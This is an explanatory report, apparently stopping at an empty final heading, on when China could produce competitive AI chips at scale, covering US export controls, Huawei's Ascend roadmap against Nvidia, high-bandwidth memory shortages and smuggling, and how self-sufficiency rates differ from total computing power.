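# When China could make competitive AI chips at scale, and how a deal could delay it

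## What China needs to make its own AI chips

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for training and running AI models. Most of the leading ones come from Nvidia, an American company that designs its chips and pays a Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, to make them. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and many of the machines needed to make them. The Chinese government has spent heavily for years on self-sufficiency in advanced chipmaking, but China's leading chip designer, Huawei, still produces only a few percent as much computing power as Nvidia. When that might change depends on a long supply chain, and Chinese firms are much closer to the world's leading firms at some steps than at others.

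### Inside the package

"Chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the finished device, in which several dies share one package. In an AI chip, the logic die does the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) holds the data and feeds it to the logic die. Memory makers build HBM by stacking dies of DRAM, ordinary working memory, and running vertical connections through the stack.

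According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, the logic die and the HBM sit side by side on an interposer, usually a slice of silicon with dense copper wiring. The interposer gives them thousands of very short data paths. Manufacturers cannot make a logic die much larger than about 850 mm², so designers who want more computing power put several in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, joins two large logic dies to eight stacks of HBM.

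Without fast memory, a powerful logic die sits idle waiting for data. Each AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, so idle time is expensive for large data centres. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

### The firms and the machines

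Engineers first design the chip's circuits with specialised software, much of it from American suppliers. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, then prints the logic dies on silicon wafers. A memory maker supplies the HBM, and a packaging firm assembles the dies and memory into a finished chip. Each of these factories depends on machines from a handful of toolmakers.

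| Step | Leading firms outside China | Main Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD | Huawei, Cambricon, T-Head (Alibaba), Kunlunxin (Baidu) |
| Logic dies | TSMC | SMIC |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT, XMC |
| Packaging | TSMC | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (sole maker) | None; prototypes only |
| Etching, deposition and other machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Naura, AMEC |

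*Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026), by the Slovak Asian studies institute CEIAS, puts SMIC three to five years behind TSMC and CXMT three to four years behind the global memory leaders. Packaging is a relative strength because foreign chip companies have sent that work to China for decades. Naura rose from eighth place among the world's chip toolmakers in 2022 to fifth in 2025, according to the market research firm TrendForce. Chinese tools now account for roughly 20 to 30 percent of the equipment that China's chip industry uses, up from about 10 percent three years earlier. But China lags most in lithography, the printing of circuits with light.

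Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing, or process node, in nanometres (nm), such as 7 nm, 5 nm or 3 nm. A lower number means more transistors fit in the same area. According to Epoch AI, the TSMC process behind Nvidia's Rubin chip packs about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 113 million for SMIC's best process in mass production.

The shorter the wavelength of its light, the finer the pattern a lithography machine can print. The most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nm light and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm, according to *Light and lasers*, an explainer from ASML, the Dutch company that leads the field. The DUV machines can print features down to 38 nm. Standard EUV machines reach 13 nm, according to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*, and the company spent more than €6 billion over 17 years developing them. China cannot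 buy EUV machines, so SMIC makes 7 nm chips by multipatterning, which means exposing the same layer several times to draw lines finer than one DUV exposure could. This adds process steps, and small alignment errors accumulate from one exposure to the next, as the engineering society IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* notes.

Those errors reduce yield, the share of manufactured dies that work. Yield also falls steeply with die size. If defects occur at random with an average density D, about e^(−DA) of dies with area A will have none. In Epoch AI's example, if 70 percent of the 137 mm² dies for Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processor work, only 12 percent of 800 mm² dies would work at the same defect density. The formula gives about 18 percent for a 665 mm² die and 35 percent for a 400 mm² die, which are roughly the sizes of the logic dies in Huawei's 2025 and 2026 flagship AI chips, respectively.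 Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason Huawei moved to a smaller die. The 70 percent figure is an assumption, but large Chinese dies do have low yields. The Taipei Times (2026) reported a yield of about 20 percent for Cambricon's best processors.

### Chinese-made, competitive, at scale

A forecast that China will "make its own AI chips" by some year could be about where the chips come from, how good they are, or how many there are. Forecasters often don't distinguish between these, so their dates can differ by years even when they agree on the facts.

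A chip can be Chinese to different degrees. A Chinese company may design a chip that a Taiwanese foundry makes. SMIC may make the logic die for a chip that uses Korean memory. Even if all of a chip's dies are Chinese, they may have been made on American, Dutch and Japanese machines. Indigenisation, the replacement of foreign designs, parts, materials and machines with Chinese ones, can be far along in one of these areas and barely begun in another.

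Whether a chip is competitive depends on whether it is judged by speed, cost, power consumption, or how well it runs the software that developers already use. "At scale" also needs a stated threshold, such as China's own demand. MERICS, a German institute for research on China, found that projected output would meet only a fraction of that demand and that every Chinese AI chip company depends on SMIC's capacity.

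Analysts add up different chips using the H100-equivalent, a unit of computing power. One unit equals one Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI calculates a chip's H100-equivalents by dividing its peak arithmetic rate by the H100's. The unit can mislead because it ignores memory and software. Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, counts as only about 0.15 of an H100, yet ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes it as arguably better than an H100 at inference, which means running finished models for users.

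Huawei designed the Ascend 910C, its leading chip in 2025, entirely in China, but has relied on foreign companies for parts of it. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said that every 910B and 910C obtained by the US government, the teardown firm TechInsights and others contained TSMC dies. US rules barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei, so Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through another company, Sophgo. Later that year, Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had again found TSMC dies in multiple samples, along with parts from the Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix. SMIC can also make the logic dies, but it uses foreign machines.

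Chip for chip, Huawei's 910C is not competitive, with about a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell. To compensate, Huawei linked 384 of them into one system, the CloudMatrix 384, which delivers 300 petaflops (300 million billion calculations a second), almost double Nvidia's 72-chip rack of the time. That works out at about 0.8 of an H100 per chip. The system draws 4.1 times as much power as the Nvidia rack. Patel and colleagues think this matters little in China, where electricity is plentiful and advanced silicon is scarce. It might well matter more to a buyer elsewhere who can choose Nvidia and pays more for electricity. Software is a further disadvantage. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei's own engineers could not get a training run to finish, according to Epoch AI, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

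Huawei's 910C output in 2025 is a poor guide to what Chinese industry could produce alone. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) puts it at 653,000 units, but Huawei could reach that number only because it had stockpiled foreign parts: more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC and much of the 13 million stacks of HBM that China had bought abroad. China's own memory makers could not have supplied anything close to that much HBM in 2025.

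### What the export controls closed off, 2022 to 2024

Before 2022, ASML already could not sell EUV machines to China. In 2020 the United States had also stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips, on the ground that TSMC uses American equipment.

The first country-wide controls came on 7 October 2022. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced licence requirements for advanced AI chips, which covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. It also restricted supplies to Chinese factories making logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below, or memory past set thresholds, and barred Americans from helping such factories without a licence. The chip rule depended partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, so Nvidia cut that speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second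 and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

A year later, in October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security closed that route. Its new rules, described in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), dropped the data-exchange test and added a limit on performance density, meaning computing power relative to the size of the die. They also required licences for sales anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters in China, so that those companies could no longer buy through foreign subsidiaries. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had a low enough arithmetic speed to stay under the new limits but kept plenty of memory bandwidth.

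The Netherlands had meanwhile begun to restrict DUV machines. From 1 September 2023 ASML needed a Dutch licence to export its NXT:2000i and later immersion models, according to its *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023). In September 2024 the Dutch government took over licensing of two older models, the 1970i and 1980i, from Washington. But a year later some SMIC sites could still receive 1980-series machines, which Patel and colleagues say are perfectly capable of 7 nm-class work.

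China kept access to foreign memory longer than to other inputs for AI chips. Until the end of 2024, Huawei could get HBM from the companies that supply Nvidia, and most of it came from Samsung. On 2 December 2024, the United States banned sales to China of HBM above a set bandwidth per unit area. According to CSIS, the threshold allows HBM2, a 2016 standard, for non-AI uses and blocks everything newer. The ban also covers Samsung and SK Hynix, because they make their memory with American machines. The same package, described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), added controls on 24 types of chipmaking machine and three types of software. It also put 140 more companies and organisations on the Entity List, the bureau's register of restricted buyers. The bureau said one of its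 two main aims was to impair China's development of its own chip industry.

The ban had two large gaps. Exporters had until 31 December to comply, and according to SemiAnalysis, Samsung shipped seven million HBM stacks to China that month, more than half of the stockpile later used in chips like the 910C. The bureau also left CXMT, the Chinese company most likely to produce HBM, off the Entity List. The Congressional Research Service noted in September 2025 that CXMT could still buy American chipmaking equipment.

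### What a deal could cover

The US government can loosen its export controls as part of a deal, and in 2025 it began to. One kind of deal lets Chinese companies buy finished chips, as when the US approved sales of the H20 to China that August. Imported chips give Chinese AI companies more computing power but don't add to China's capacity to make chips. If such a deal speeds or slows Chinese chipmaking, it does so mainly by changing how many customers Huawei and Cambricon have and how much money they can raise.

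Concessions on the software, memory and machines used to make chips can increase China's own production. In July 2025 the United States lifted licence requirements on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to American firms. Beijing has also asked for looser controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel and colleagues note that the request did not cover lithography machines or access to TSMC, which they take as evidence that memory was the more severe shortage. Imported HBM would let Huawei finish more chips within months, but Huawei would still depend on foreign suppliers whose shipments could be cut off again. Imported machines would take longer to increase output, but they would stay in Chinese factories if the deal collapsed.

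A different kind of deal, so far only proposed, would limit production. The two governments would agree on how many AI chips, or how much capacity to make them, each side may have, and would need a way to check compliance. The limit would directly restrict the scale of production, even if China could by then make every part itself.

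## The view that China stays far behind through 2030

Two year-by-year comparisons of Huawei and Nvidia conclude that China will remain far behind. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and thinks it unlikely to catch up by 2030. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which McGuire wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) in December 2025, forecast that Huawei's output would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027, even if Huawei made far more chips than most analysts expected.

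Both forecasts compare Huawei with Nvidia's total output, calculated as the power of each chip multiplied by the number of chips. Neither sets a percentage of that output at which Huawei would count as competitive. According to both, Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's, and Huawei can't make enough of them to compensate.

### Ascend and Nvidia, chip for chip

Huawei's flagship for 2026, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same logic dies but different memory. Both reach 2 petaflops in FP4, a format that stores each number in four bits to gain speed. Nvidia's B300, a late version of Blackwell, reaches 13.5 petaflops in FP4, or 6.75 times as much. In FP8, a more precise eight-bit format, the 950 reaches 1 petaflop, about half the H100's speed.

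The 950 is also less powerful than the 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, by the measure that US export rules use. McGuire took this as a sign that SMIC was struggling, and that TSMC might have made the logic dies for most or all of the earlier chips. Huawei's switch to smaller dies, which Epoch AI attributes to yield, fits that reading.

The 950 compares better with the B300 on memory and price. The 950DT, the version with HBM, moves 4 terabytes a second between memory and logic, half the B300's rate. Huawei has published no price, but Epoch AI assumes about $20,000, against $40,000 for the B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips offer equal memory bandwidth per dollar. This matters because running finished models often depends more on bandwidth than on arithmetic. Software limitations offset some of the advantage. According to McGuire,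 DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed only 60 percent as well as an H100, although it has about 80 percent of the H100's computing power on paper.

Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips with each generation up to the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. SMIC's next process will raise transistor density by only about 20 percent, so most of the improvement has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Larger dies have lower yields, and when a large package fails, Huawei loses all the logic and memory inside it. Nvidia is enlarging its packages too, and its chips, made by TSMC, have about twice the transistor density of Huawei's. Epoch AI expects the 970 to be the first Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024, so Huawei would be about four years behind.

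In both forecasts, the gap between the two companies' best chips grows to about 17 times in 2027. Huawei has since moved its schedule forward. It now plans to launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026), three quarters early (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). The 960DT should have twice the 950's arithmetic speed. Nvidia's Rubin runs at 35 petaflops in FP4, so the gap would be about ninefold. But a launch date is weak evidence of volume, and Peddie noted that Huawei itself admitted that supply could not keep up.

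Huawei's next linked system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, has up to 8,192 chips, compared with 384 in the CloudMatrix. Nvidia's racks give each of 72 chips a full-speed connection to all the others at once. Huawei can't do that for thousands of chips, so its software has to keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. Epoch AI considers large systems the area where Huawei is most competitive, but the company hasn't published the bandwidth figures that would show how well they work. Larger systems also use up scarce chips faster. McGuire calculated that, even under his most generous assumptions, Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, while Nvidia would build almost 300,000 of its racks.

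### The memory behind Huawei's 2026 output

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make about 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, its output comes to 23 million H100-equivalents and Huawei's to 880,000. Even at the end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range most favourable to Huawei, Huawei reaches only 6 percent of Nvidia's total.

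Epoch AI's 1.5 million figure matches Huawei's own expectation, as reported by the Wall Street Journal. Epoch AI estimated how much memory Huawei could get from each source and how many chips that memory would supply. In the table's last column, a 950 counts as about 0.5 of an H100 and a 910C as about 0.8.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
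| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM, stretched by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Chinese HBM therefore supports only about a seventh of Huawei's computing power in 2026. Foreign HBM supports more than 40 percent, and a similar share comes from the 950PR, which apparently uses no HBM. Epoch AI infers from the 950PR's bandwidth and a purported photograph that its memory resembles LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type common in phones. Huawei designed the chip for prefill, the stage in which a model processes the user's prompt. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic but less bandwidth than decoding, when the model produces its answer and the chip has to read the model's weights repeatedly.

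Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the rest of its stockpile of foreign memory in 2026. It assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of China's 13 million foreign stacks, or about 166 million gigabytes at 16 gigabytes each. By the end of 2025, Huawei had used this memory in roughly 300,000 910Bs, with 64 gigabytes each, and 610,000 910Cs, with 128 gigabytes each. If a fifth of the packages failed, those chips consumed about 122 million gigabytes. The remainder would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Some of the 2025 chips used smuggled memory instead, which left enough in the stockpile for another 150,000.

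According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei had stockpiled 2.9 million TSMC dies, enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, which need two dies each. SemiAnalysis later estimated, according to The Decoder, that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, and that the dies would run out within nine months. McGuire wrote that the number of 910Bs and 910Cs made entirely in China was unknown. The 950 will be a better test of what SMIC can do, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to rely on SMIC much more for that chip.

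Smuggling is the least certain part of the estimate, and Epoch AI calls its own figure highly speculative. It looked at the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors, treated anything above their normal sales as smuggled HBM, and converted the money into memory at $15 a gigabyte. The price in China now looks much higher. In November 2026, *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarised an investigation by The Information in which a Shenzhen broker said one unit of HBM3E, a recent generation, cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. For a 24-gigabyte stack, that would be about $170 a gigabyte. A broker at the end of a smuggling route naturally charges more than a distributor, but if distributors have also raised their prices, the same revenue represents less memory than Epoch AI assumed.

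The investigation also described how some of the memory gets into China. American rules ban exports of HBM on its own, but whether a finished chip package can be exported depends on its processor. One smuggler designs processors too weak to be useful in a data centre, and packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to them. Couriers carry the packages from Hong Kong to the mainland, where workshops melt the solder and remove the memory, cracking or warping many of the stacks. The account depends on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes.

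Huawei's output of the 950DT may also fall short. 中财网's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026), a Chinese financial news report citing brokers' research, gave the same target of about 750,000 for the 950PR, but said that limited production capacity would keep Huawei from supplying the 950DT at scale until the end of 2026 or early 2027. If Huawei supplied no 950DTs in 2026, its output that year would drop to about 720,000 H100-equivalents, or 3 percent of Nvidia's.

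### With Chinese HBM alone

Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei will depend on HBM that Chinese companies make or smugglers bring in. Epoch AI therefore calculates a baseline for 2026 to 2028 in which Huawei has only Chinese HBM.

The calculation starts with the number of silicon wafers that CXMT devotes to HBM. SemiAnalysis put this at 5,000 a month in late 2025 and expects 30,000 for 2026, 55,000 for 2027 and 100,000 for 2028. Epoch AI treats these as rates that CXMT reaches only at the end of each year, and allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. Together, these adjustments cut Huawei's estimated 2026 output from domestic HBM by a factor of four. XMC, a smaller memory maker, adds a tenth of CXMT's volume.

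Next, Epoch AI assumes Huawei gets all of XMC's HBM and a share of CXMT's that falls from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028 as Cambricon, Alibaba and others take more. It subtracts manufacturing losses, divides the remaining gigabytes by the memory in each Ascend chip, and converts the chips into H100-equivalents. It does the same for Nvidia, starting with 52 percent of world HBM output in 2026 and 44 percent in 2027 and 2028.

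In this model, memory limits the number of chips, so the gap in total computing power between Nvidia and Huawei is the gap in usable HBM multiplied by the gap in computing power per gigabyte. The table shows Nvidia's lead in both arithmetic and memory bandwidth.

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Arithmetic per gigabyte | 2.7× | 9× |
| **Total arithmetic** | **nearly 200×** | **about 100×** |
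| Bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96× | 2.9× |
| **Total bandwidth** | **71×** | **32×** |

China's main problem in 2026 is a shortage of memory. By 2028 it has much more memory, but Nvidia gets far more computing power out of each gigabyte. Huawei's output grows to just under 1 million H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to nearly 100 million, so Huawei still makes only about 1 percent as much as Nvidia. Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges are wide, but even at their extremes Nvidia makes more than 20 times as much as Huawei.

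The 200-fold figure for 2026 leaves out the 950PR, because that chip doesn't use HBM. If its memory does come from CXMT, Huawei could make about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 with only Chinese memory, and Nvidia's lead would be about 46-fold. Epoch AI found no sign of further chips with slower memory in Huawei's roadmap, but in September Huawei announced a 960PR for the third quarter of 2027. If it uses the same kind of memory as the 950PR, the baseline is too low for later years as well, at least for prefill.

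Part of the change between 2026 and 2028 also comes from Huawei's own designs. Epoch AI assumes that each 950DT made in 2026 carries 96 gigabytes of memory. The Ascend 960, Huawei's main chip in the 2028 estimate, is twice as fast at arithmetic, but its 960DT version has three times the memory, 288 gigabytes, so it does a third less arithmetic per gigabyte. Launching the 960DT early will therefore make each chip stronger but won't raise Huawei's total computing power as long as memory is the limit. Huawei could put less memory beside each logic die, but it would then need more logic dies from SMIC.

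### More memory, from factories or smugglers

China's HBM production should keep growing after 2028. Analysts expect CXMT to triple its total DRAM capacity by 2030, and Epoch AI thinks the share used for HBM could rise from 9 percent in 2026 to more than 30 percent. CXMT's HBM capacity would then be about ten times what it was at the end of 2026.

In Epoch AI's optimistic case, all Chinese memory makers together reach 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30 percent of them for HBM. An existing estimate puts the total well below that, at 1.4 million wafers. The optimistic case would mean 18 times the HBM capacity of late 2026, and Huawei could then make roughly 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Nvidia would still make about seven times as many, even if its output stopped growing in 2028.

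This rough calculation assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980 in 2030. That chip has no published specifications, so Epoch AI had to guess its speed and memory. The calculation doesn't depend on two possible breakthroughs, because Epoch AI expects Chinese EUV machines after 2030 and expects vertically stacked logic dies to reach Ascend chips only in 2030. Still, 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents would be between half and four-fifths of what Nvidia is making in 2026. In this scenario, China ends the decade far behind Nvidia but makes AI chips on a scale that only Nvidia's suppliers reach today.

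Even large-scale smuggling would leave Huawei far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied, its output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11 percent of Nvidia's. At $15 a gigabyte, the memory would cost more than $40 billion, which Epoch AI already considers implausible. At the Shenzhen broker's price, it would cost over $400 billion. SMIC would also have to make more than ten times as many logic dies, which the estimate assumes it could do.

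### The CFR forecast and what has happened since

McGuire built two scenarios from public estimates of Huawei's production, without modeling memory. Those estimates ranged from 200,000 to 400,000 chips for 2025. In the median scenario, Huawei makes 400,000 chips in 2025, 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. The high scenario doubles all three numbers. For Nvidia, he assumed 4.5 million chips in 2025 and growth of 50 percent a year, which he considered conservative because Nvidia's production had doubled in 2025.

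The 5, 4 and 2 percent figures come from the high scenario. In the median scenario, Huawei starts below 3 percent and falls to 1 percent by 2027. Its share shrinks even though it makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, because Nvidia also makes more chips, and each new generation of them is much more powerful. McGuire added that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output.

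Later estimates show that his median scenario was too pessimistic about Huawei's volumes. Epoch AI estimates 800,000 Huawei chips for 2025, the same as his high case, and 1.5 million for 2026, halfway between his two scenarios. It estimates 5.9 million Nvidia chips for 2026, fewer than the 6.75 million he called conservative. It still puts the share for 2026 at just under 4 percent, close to his high case. The two forecasts are not fully independent, since both rely on Huawei's and Nvidia's roadmaps and on SemiAnalysis's research into Huawei's supplies.

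His figure for 2027 now looks somewhat low because it assumes that Huawei makes only 950s that year. If half of the 4 million chips in the high scenario were 960s, which have twice the computing power, Huawei would reach about 3 percent instead of 2. That would take a lot of memory. According to Stan, Huawei has told some customers that the 960DT will largely use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find that memory themselves.

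McGuire wrote the piece to oppose the Trump administration's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, and his case is stronger if Huawei is weak. But his high scenario is generous to Huawei, and he published his assumptions, so readers can check how much his conclusion depends on them.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The largest assumption in Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 is that Nvidia's output will rise more than fourfold in two years. Much of that growth comes from the Rubin Ultra, a chip whose design isn't settled. It was first reported to have a terabyte of memory, but Nvidia has since explored versions with as little as 192 gigabytes because HBM is scarce. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes and only slightly more arithmetic than Rubin. If Nvidia built a chip with a terabyte of memory and twice Rubin's speed, its lead in arithmetic per gigabyte would be about fourfold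 rather than ninefold, and the same supply of HBM would yield less than half as much computing power.

Huawei would stay far below Nvidia through 2028 even if Nvidia's output stopped growing. If Nvidia stayed at its 2026 level of 23 million H100-equivalents, Huawei's 1 million in 2028 would be about 4 percent of that. If Huawei also had twice as much Chinese HBM as Epoch AI expects, it would reach 9 percent. The more specific claim that Huawei stays at around 1 percent is fragile, because it depends on both Nvidia's growth and Huawei's HBM supply.

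It is unclear how much CXMT's expansion will ease China's memory shortage. Epoch AI puts Chinese HBM two generations behind the leaders, while *Escape Velocity*, from the industry analysis firm Futurum, puts it one generation behind, with CXMT shipping the equivalent of HBM3E in 2026. Better memory would make each Ascend chip faster at running models, but it wouldn't fix a shortage in the total amount of memory. Huawei's reliance on foreign memory for its next flagship suggests that the shortage hasn't eased. Chip packaging or logic dies could also prove scarcer than memory, in which case Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei would be too high.

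The choice of measure matters more. On memory bandwidth, Huawei's HBM chips reach 1.4 percent of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 3.2 percent in 2028, and the gap narrows faster than it does on arithmetic because Nvidia's bandwidth has improved more slowly than its arithmetic speed. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled every 1.4 to 1.7 years in the two most relevant number formats, while memory bandwidth took about 3.3 years to double. If arithmetic speed doubles every 1.4 years, a company four years behind has about a seventh of Nvidia's arithmetic speed but nearly half its bandwidth. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has almost exactly these fractions of the speed and bandwidth of Nvidia's B300. Huawei is therefore better placed to serve users than to train new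 models, which needs both arithmetic speed and bandwidth.

Both forecasts also leave out other Chinese chip designers, the most important of which is Cambricon. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng 2026) reported that the two companies were set to dominate China's AI server market. Including the other designers raises China's total only slightly, because they compete with Huawei for the same HBM. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, Huawei gets about two-thirds of China's HBM supply in 2028. If the other designers used their share as well as Huawei, China as a whole would make about 1.5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. The United States also has other designers. McGuire estimated that 300,000 Cambricon chips would add 12 percent to Huawei's output in his high scenario for 2025, while Google's chips would add 34 percent to Nvidia's.

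Nvidia's total output may not be the right yardstick, because Nvidia sells to customers around the world and a Chinese AI company doesn't need a large share of the world's chips to train one strong model. At the end of 2025 the largest AI data centre, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had computing power equal to about 275,000 H200s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s. Huawei's 2026 output would in theory fill three data centres of that size, but the chips go to hundreds of customers, who also need them to serve users. The computing power needed to compete is also rising. According to McGuire, the amount used in the largest training runs has grown by an average of 4.2 times a year since 2018.

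Comparing Huawei's output with Chinese demand is a better test of whether China can supply itself than comparing it with Nvidia's output. McGuire thinks that demand is growing faster than Huawei can expand, but he doesn't estimate its size. He reports that American cloud companies invest about seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, so Huawei's output looks several times larger relative to the Chinese market than relative to Nvidia's output. But Chinese companies spend less partly because they can't get enough chips, so their current spending understates what they would buy if they could.

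## The view that China will soon supply itself

Analysts who measure Chinese chipmakers against Chinese demand rather than against Nvidia are much more optimistic. Morgan Stanley's *China's AI Accelerators* (Chan, Yu and colleagues, April 2026) forecast that Chinese suppliers would meet 86 percent of China's demand for AI chips by 2030. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (August 2026) put the domestic share of the high-end market at nearly 90 percent for 2026.

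Both numbers are self-sufficiency rates, meaning the share of China's AI chip purchases that comes from Chinese suppliers. The rate can rise because Chinese companies make more chips or because China imports fewer, and both happened in 2026.

### Where the percentages come from

The 86 percent forecast repeats one from a slightly earlier Morgan Stanley report. The bank has published at least two other figures for 2030, which were reported by the Vietnamese website index.vn and by 杨 in *大摩重磅报告*, a Chinese summary from mid-2026. Deng reported that in June TrendForce had given a lower figure for 2026.

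| Forecast | Chinese share | Year | Market | Implied Chinese sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, in Chan and colleagues | 86% | 2030 | AI chips, $67 billion | $58 billion |
| Morgan Stanley, in index.vn | 76% | 2030 | AI chips, $67 billion | $51 billion |
| Morgan Stanley, in 杨 | about 70% | 2030 | AI chips, $91 billion | $64 billion |
| TrendForce, in Deng | 79% | 2026 | AI servers, including chips that internet companies design for themselves | – |
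| TrendForce | nearly 90% | 2026 | High-end AI chips | – |

Morgan Stanley cut its forecast for Chinese companies' share of the 2030 market from 86 to 70 percent, even though it now expects them to sell more chips that year, measured in dollars, than it did in April. The forecast share fell because the bank roughly tripled its forecast for foreign companies' sales.

Nvidia officially shipped no new AI chips to Chinese customers in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. In 2025, Nvidia supplied 2.2 million of the 4 million chips that China obtained, and Huawei supplied 812,000. TrendForce expects shipments of Chinese high-end chips to grow by more than 83 percent in 2026. If that growth applied to all of the roughly 1.6 million Chinese chips sold in 2025, Chinese companies would ship about 3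 million. If those chips made up the 90 percent share in the article's headline, the whole market would be about 3.3 million chips, fewer than in 2025. This calculation is rough, and its sources may define the market differently, but it suggests that much of the rise in the domestic share came from lost imports.

Analysts also disagree about the recent past, and forecasts for 2030 can hardly be more precise than estimates for 2025. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market that year was 40 percent according to the investment bank Bernstein and 55 percent according to the count of chips. TrendForce estimated that all foreign suppliers together had only 34 percent of the AI server market.

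"Domestic" also refers to the company that sells the chip, not the factory that makes it. Chan and colleagues recommend Iluvatar, a Chinese chip designer, as a company that would gain from the switch to domestic chips, partly because TSMC can legally make its chips. Even if Chinese suppliers reached 86 percent, some of their chips might still be made in Taiwan.

### How China can be 80 percent self-sufficient and far behind

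The numbers in this table are invented to show how the self-sufficiency rate relates to total computing power. All amounts are in millions of H100-equivalents a year.

| Illustration | Made by Chinese suppliers | Imported | Total obtained | Self-sufficiency rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few imports | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 80% |
| Many imports | 0.8 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 20% |
| Many imports, triple the domestic output | 2.4 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 43% |

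If China imported few chips, it would be 80 percent self-sufficient but would obtain only about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia makes in 2026. That case is not far from reality, since Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents. The forecasts that China will soon meet most of its own purchases and that it will stay far behind Nvidia can therefore both be right.

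If China imported enough chips to give its AI companies four times the computing power, its self-sufficiency rate would fall to 20 percent, even though its own chip industry hadn't changed. If Chinese suppliers then tripled their output, the rate would still be about half what it was with few imports.

The rate also leaves out unmet demand. A company that wants 10,000 chips and can get only 2,000, all from Huawei, counts as fully self-sufficient.

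### Cheap enough for the Chinese market

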